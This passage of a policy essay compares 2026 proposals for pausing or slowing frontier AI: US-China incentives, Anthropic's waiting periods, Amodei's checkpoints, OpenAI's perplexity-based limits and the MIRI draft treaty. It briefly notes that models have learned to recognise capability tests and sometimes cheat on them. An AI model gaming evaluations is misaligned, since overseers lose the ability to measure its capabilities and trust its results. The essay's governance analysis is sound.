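China and the United States might also want different kinds of pause. If everyone stopped today, the United States would keep its lead for as long as the pause lasted, so it has reason to prefer an immediate stop. China has reason to prefer a ceiling, where everyone stops at an agreed level of capability, because Chinese companies could continue until they reached it and would be even with American ones when the pause ended. The United States would lose its lead under a ceiling, much as it would in a unilateral pause, but China would also have to stop there.

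*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a conversation from August 2026, gives reasons to doubt that any such agreement would last. Its author supported a pause at the start and was warier of one by the end. The other speaker, antra, who contributes to a group called Anima Labs, argued that a government gains little from secret weapons of mass destruction, because they work mainly as a threat, but could benefit from powerful AI in secret. Antra therefore expected the reward for cheating to be enormous, and expected much of the world's computing power to move to the black market once governments threatened to regulate it. Antra thought that countries could regulate the training of new AI for at most three or four years, and probably less, before somebody defected (*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*).

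The three-year figure came up in an informal chat, with no calculation behind it. Fithian argues that large-scale cheating would be hard to hide, which counts against the figure, at least until training methods improve a great deal. But if antra is right, even an international pause could last only a limited time. Three years would still be several times as long as the American lead, but people would again have to decide when to pause.

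### What the companies have offered

In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down. According to Tech Trenches, the pledge applied only if every rival did the same, so Anthropic would never have to keep it, because one rival would always refuse. That is a fair criticism of this pledge, but a conditional promise can still be a first step. If two companies each promise to stop if the other does, they need only a way to check. If every rival must join, a single company can block the slowdown.

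Amodei proposes checking on companies through embedded evaluators, outsiders from organisations such as METR who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Amodei calls this the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz calls the commitments excellent but says neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because companies have intellectual property to protect.

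OpenAI wants the whole industry to agree on common safety rules. Its leaders argued in November that without such rules, careful companies would lose to rivals who ignored the risks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. They also said they would rather give up superintelligence entirely than lose human control by building it. But they did not say what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their proposed measure of capability, perplexity, is also hard to compare between companies because laboratories calculate it differently, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. A rival could not use it to check whether OpenAI had stopped at an agreed threshold.

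Competition law is another obstacle, because a court might treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law that bound every company would avoid the question, and Amodei now asks for one. Under his proposal, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait (Mynavi News). This would not change the ranking of the American companies, but it could shrink their lead over China. If every wait delayed the next generation by its full length, two to six waits would use up a lead of 6 to 12 months, though in practice companies would get other work done in the meantime.

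Mowshowitz reads Amodei's warning about authoritarian states as an objection to stopping without China, and asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. Mowshowitz suspects not, because Amodei has other objections to a pause. If so, an agreement with China would not change Amodei's mind, and the argument about rivals matters less to his position than it seems.

### Washington and Beijing

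In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's word for AI in general. The two countries also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

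Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only Xi's more general call to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). An agreement about the military use of AI would not limit anyone's training of stronger models, and neither government has announced talks about limiting it.

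Both leaders have given reasons to expect slow progress. Trump gave his speech against global regulation at the same summit. Xi talks more about cooperation, but in July he described it as sharing open-source AI and helping poorer countries develop their own. He also warned that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new chip rule, which took effect the day the two men met.

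The dialogue could still prepare for a pause that neither government wants yet. Fist and colleagues recommend using it to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to get verification measures ready. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

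America and China may disagree about when to negotiate seriously. Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when America has a large lead, which is a reason to build up the lead first. If China were far behind, it might welcome a halt that kept America from pulling further ahead. But it might also refuse to freeze its position when it was weakest, particularly if American export controls had caused that weakness.

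## Can a halt be agreed now and triggered later?

If the United States would rather freeze AI while it leads, and China would rather freeze it after catching up, both might find it easier to sign a halt that neither has to begin yet. Rival companies are in much the same position. The arrangements of this kind proposed since 2023 vary widely. Some would only give governments the ability to stop development. Others name a capability threshold, a waiting period or a target year, and a few would slow development rather than stop it.

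### Building the means to stop

Thomas Larsen's *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, posted to the EA Forum debate on 16 September 2023, includes an early proposal to give governments brakes, meaning the ability to stop frontier development quickly if it becomes dangerous. A government can build brakes without deciding beforehand when to use them. This makes them easier to accept, but it also leaves officials to judge when to stop, probably while companies are telling them that it's too soon.

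The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 asked for something similar. They wanted the US government to build the capacity to slow AI development, but the government would still have to decide when to use it and how much to slow down.

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has done the most detailed groundwork. It wants countries to build and then use an "off switch", its term for the legal, technical and institutional means of restricting AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who are on the team, caps training compute below what frontier models already use. It needs no trigger because frontier training would have to stop as soon as the treaty took effect. The halt would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would work if countries adopted it today,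 but that the political will does not yet exist and that better training methods could weaken the treaty. The verification they propose may therefore become less effective the longer countries wait to use it.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published a plan in July 2026 that would slow AI development for years. Axios' *First look* reports that under the plan, the major powers would delay superintelligence until 2040, and the United States and China would verify each other's slowdown. Companies in several countries would then approach superintelligence slowly, sharing everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work. Larsen, one of the plan's six authors, wants that development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

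How strict the plan would be depends on how much progress the single year would otherwise have brought. At 2026 growth rates, more computing power and better methods together multiply the effective compute behind a frontier model by 15 to 30 each year. Spread over ten years, that growth would be a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 a year. Cheaper chips would supply nearly all of it, so companies could hardly increase their spending or improve their methods. But the plan is meant for a year in which AI does much of the research. If AI would otherwise have made ten years of progress at today's rate in that year, the plan would only hold development to its present pace.

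### Amodei's checkpoints and waiting periods

Amodei said in September that pacing does not mean halting training, but he suggested checkpoints that would work as conditional pauses. When a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would have to show that it had certain safety properties before developing it further or deploying it, according to NDTV Profit. Amodei also considered limits on training compute and on using AI to improve AI, but thought companies might get around those more easily than tests of how a model behaves.

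He described four levels of international agreement. Governments would first ban the most dangerous uses, such as developing biological weapons, then require safety assessments before release, then limit how far AI may improve itself, and eventually restrict the overall pace of AI development. A state that secretly broke a limit on pace could gain a lot of power, so that limit needs the strongest verification. He therefore expects this level, the closest to a pause, to be the hardest to reach.

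By 30 November Amodei had turned the domestic part into an outline for an American law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. Regulators could block any of these steps. A qualified agency, such as the US government body CAISI, would set the capability thresholds for training and deployment, but Amodei did not suggest any values.

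The outline also includes the 60-to-90-day wait before a new model may help improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day version over time, and that Amodei thinks even a short delay stops a new model from immediately helping to develop its successor. He calls the company's measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

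A waiting period is a small conditional pause on one use of a model. It starts when a company finishes training a stronger model and ends after a set number of days, regardless of what the company has learned, unless the agency extends it. A checkpoint ends only when the company has produced the required evidence, so it could last a week or several years.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI speeds up its own development to calculate the effect of a wait after each new AI model. A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

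Suppose each model makes research 30 per cent faster than the one before. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would take 46 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by only 14 days. It would take nine such waits to delay them by 126 days.

Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two. From one of Gould and Bostock's two results to the other, delay grows by about 1.9 days for each additional day of waiting. If that rate held for longer waits, a 90-day wait after every model would gain about six months, and gaining a full year would require a wait of about six months. Checkpoints could gain more time because they stop training, but nobody can say how much until somebody sets the thresholds.

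The law would also need clear definitions. Otherwise, a company could release many slightly better models, none of them "much more capable" than the last, and never have to wait. It could also describe general research as safety work, which the outline exempts. An evaluator embedded in the company might notice either tactic, but would need those definitions to object.

### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

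Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed people, which would rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. Their plan follows a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, NDTV Profit reported.

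OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. To calculate it, evaluators give the model some text and record the probability it assigned to each piece that came next. If the probabilities for *n* pieces are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gave each correct piece a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Evaluators can always collect more text, so they would not run out of material the way METR has run out of long tasks.

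Laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare partly because models cut text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose model A uses pieces of four characters and has a perplexity of 8, while model B uses pieces of five characters and has a perplexity of 10. B predicts text better despite its higher, and so seemingly worse, perplexity. Over 20 characters, B makes four predictions and gives the correct text a chance of 1 in 10,000, while A makes five and gives it a chance of 1 in 32,768. Regulators could fix this by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring perplexity per character.

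A harder problem is that perplexity mostly reflects what a model learned in pretraining. Post-training can make a model a far better programmer or hacker without making it better at predicting ordinary text. If a treaty relied on perplexity alone, developers could keep making models more dangerous without changing their official scores. OpenAI would use other tests alongside it, but models have learned to recognise those tests and sometimes cheat on them.

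It's also unclear how a perplexity score would show that a system was too far ahead of people. OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity over time, although the figures are commercially sensitive. That would at least show outsiders how quickly OpenAI is progressing, if they trust the numbers.

### The proposals side by side

"Not set" in the table means that the proposal leaves the matter to later decisions.

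| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Length | Exit condition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen's brakes (2023) | An emergency | Government | Not set | Not set | Government power over developers |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July 2026) | Not set; concerns automated AI research | US government, with other countries | Not set | Not set | A capacity the government has yet to build |
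| AI Futures Project (July 2026) | None; starts when the powers agree | Major powers, led by the US and China | Until about 2040 | The world is ready for superintelligence | Mutual verification and open companies |
| Amodei's checkpoints (September and November 2026) | A model passes a capability threshold | An agency | As long as it takes | Safety has improved to match | A law that lets regulators block training, internal use and release |
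| Amodei's proposed wait (November 2026) | A company trains a much more capable model | The law, with an agency able to extend | 60 to 90 days at first | Time runs out | Law |
| Anthropic's wait (November 2026) | Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | 14 days | Time runs out | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's limits (November 2026) | A model reaches a threshold set partly by perplexity | Not set | As long as it takes | Developer shows adequate safeguards | Shared industry standards, no stated penalty |
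| MIRI team's draft treaty (2025) | None; starts when the treaty takes effect | Coalition led by the US and China | Open-ended | Development can continue without catastrophic risk | Chip tracking, inspections and bans on dangerous research |

Only the checkpoints and OpenAI's limits are full conditional pauses, with both a trigger and an exit that depends on evidence. Neither includes numbers. The anonymous researcher's 2023 trigger did, but people could still have disagreed about whether models had met it.

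### A date or a danger sign

In September 2026, people on an online forum debated whether agreeing to pause later makes sense. The writer who started the debate argued that pausing as soon as possible is simpler and more robust than agreeing to a pause and then starting it at just the right moment.

One critic replied that this left out an agreement to pause on a fixed date. Companies need some time to stop their training runs after signing an agreement. If they agreed only to stop "as soon as possible", each could delay while claiming to be doing its best, and the others could not tell who was sincere. If they promised to stop within two weeks, anyone could see who had broken the promise, but that would already be an agreement to pause at a set time in the future.

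The same critic thought a date would be easy to coordinate on. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on because each expects the others to choose it. No date is a Schelling point yet, but a company could create one by announcing it. For example, Anthropic could promise to stop all frontier training by the end of a given month if OpenAI promised the same. Campaigners had already asked for something similar. A reader of Grace's post, *AI pause the case for ASAP*, wrote that about 110 people would march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 11 July to ask their chief executives to promise publicly to pause if the others did. Because such a promise depends on what rivals do rather than on how capable AI has become, it doesn't require measuring danger, but someone still has to check that the rivals have stopped.

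Another reader warned that developers would rush to beat the date. They might borrow heavily against future earnings, hire more people and buy as much compute as possible before the pause. The nuclear powers did much the same before their testing halt in 1958. Someone else doubted that AI companies could behave this way under public pressure, because many of their staff are worried about the race and few people will accept a loss of social standing to speed it up.

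At the growth rates of 2026, a company that rushed to double the compute in its last run before the deadline would get about two and a half to three months ahead of the trend. A fourfold increase would gain five to six months, which would cancel most of the benefit of a six-month pause but only a small part of the benefit of a five-year one. The last model before the pause would also be stronger than it would have been without the rush, and companies would have tested it in a hurry. The two-week version would avoid most of this, because such short notice leaves little time to raise money, connect new chips and complete a run that takes months.

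A capability trigger gives companies no deadline to beat, because anyone who speeds up brings the halt forward. But it rewards companies for making their models look weaker. A company could put little effort into the tests that count, or improve its models in ways the tests do not measure. A capability trigger also responds to danger, unlike a fixed date, which applies whether or not AI is safe and could come too late if progress is faster than the negotiators expected.

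Negotiators could agree to begin the halt when a model passes the threshold or on a set date, whichever comes first. The date would limit the damage if the tests failed, and the threshold would start the halt sooner if progress sped up. Companies could still rush before the date, and the parties would have more to settle before signing.

A reader on the forum also raised a problem for any halt with a threshold just below the danger. Even if nobody trained a better model, people would keep finding better software, instructions and business uses for existing ones. The reader thought these improvements probably would not lead to a takeover by self-improving AI but could matter for hacking, bioterrorism and economic disruption. A threshold meant to prevent those harms would have to be low enough to leave room for improvements made after the halt.

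### Would anyone keep the promise?

The forum writer's claim about robustness depends partly on how many things can go wrong. For a conditional pause to work after governments adopt it, somebody has to notice that the trigger has been reached, the responsible body has to declare it, and the developers have to obey. To take invented numbers, if each step happened three times out of four, the pause would work 42 per cent of the time. A conditional pause with a 24 per cent chance of adoption would then be about as likely to succeed as an immediate pause that had a 10 per cent chance of adoption and always worked. An immediate pause can also fail after adoption, but someone who prefers a conditional pause has to believe that it would be considerably easier to get adopted.

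There is some reason to think a halt can be agreed now and triggered later. Anthropic and OpenAI reject an immediate halt, yet both now ask for rules that would hold back models lacking adequate safeguards. One critic rightly called "weeks if not months" an optimistic estimate for negotiating an enforceable pause, and was also right that an early pause needs most of the same diplomacy as a later one. But the companies may like these rules partly because the rules do not yet bind them.

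The most relevant precedent is the promise Anthropic made in 2023, and later dropped, to pause if a set trigger was reached. Any company approaching a threshold could give the same reasons for dropping its own promise. A promise to stop later is easy to make, but it becomes harder to keep as models grow more valuable. The people who have to keep it may not be the ones who made it.

It would help if somebody other than the company had the power to order a stop. Amodei's proposed law would let an agency block training and would keep companies liable for harm even when they have complied. Mowshowitz supports the idea but doubts that it would work as described. He expects that a company could game the risk assessments if it wanted to, and says Anthropic already has one framework written to satisfy California's law and another for its real policy. Tests and audits also need consequences, and he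 would like Anthropic to explain what those would be.

Two governments could make a treaty harder to abandon by giving up some of their ability to race. If most new chips were inference-only, a government that wanted to resume training would first have to find or build other chips, which would give the other side time to respond. Permanently stationing inspectors in data centres would have a similar effect. These measures take years to put in place, so a treaty could rely on them if it were signed now, but not if it were signed at the last minute.

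OpenAI's leaders want every frontier developer to join their promise to give up superintelligence if building it would mean losing human control. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping its creation would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They thought it would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might not work. If that is still true, OpenAI could keep its promise while somebody else builds superintelligence anyway. Both positions could be right, but OpenAI needs to explain who would stop the others.

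### Who would accept which proposal

People who want an early pause would accept the MIRI team's treaty, since it is an early pause with the verification worked out. Some would also accept the AI Futures Project's plan, which begins as soon as the powers agree and lasts longer than most proposed pauses, though development would continue throughout.

They have mostly rejected Amodei's proposals. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared frontier development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He said Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when the only safe thing was to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude before AI became overwhelmingly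 capable. Six 14-day waits would delay progress by at most 84 days, and Gould and Bostock's result suggests the delay would be shorter. He is right that the wait is short, but his comparison leaves out the checkpoints, which could stop development if a regulator set them low enough.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The ban is stricter than a pause in that it has no end date, but it leaves developers free to continue until they reach AI "too powerful for humans to control." It therefore works like a trigger, and someone would have to set it well below superintelligence to stop developers in time. Without that margin, people who want to pause now would get the last-minute halt they distrust.

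Amodei's checkpoints best suit people who want a late pause. Development could continue while models were useful to safety researchers, then stop at a threshold until the evidence was good enough. Davidson prefers slowing down to stopping, which fits the 60-to-90-day wait as well, although a delay of about four months is much shorter than he and Amodei want. The proposal still lacks a threshold, so late pausers cannot yet tell whether they would like it, because it might halt development two years before the danger or two weeks before.

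Anthropic's 14-day wait satisfies neither group on its own, because it gives researchers little time and does not restrict training. OpenAI's limits are closer to a late pause, but they have no numbers, deciding body or penalties, so they would not yet stop a company that wanted to continue.

Early and late pausers could both support Larsen's brakes and the requests in the employees' letter, for different reasons. Grace thinks building the machinery for one pause makes the next easier, and a government planning a late pause needs the same machinery to carry it out. Agreeing to build it would not settle when to use it. Late pausers would have to accept that officials might use it sooner than they liked, and early pausers that officials might never use it. Opposition would come mainly from people who want no pause at all, because they have good reason to expect that a government able to stop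 AI development quickly would be more likely to try.
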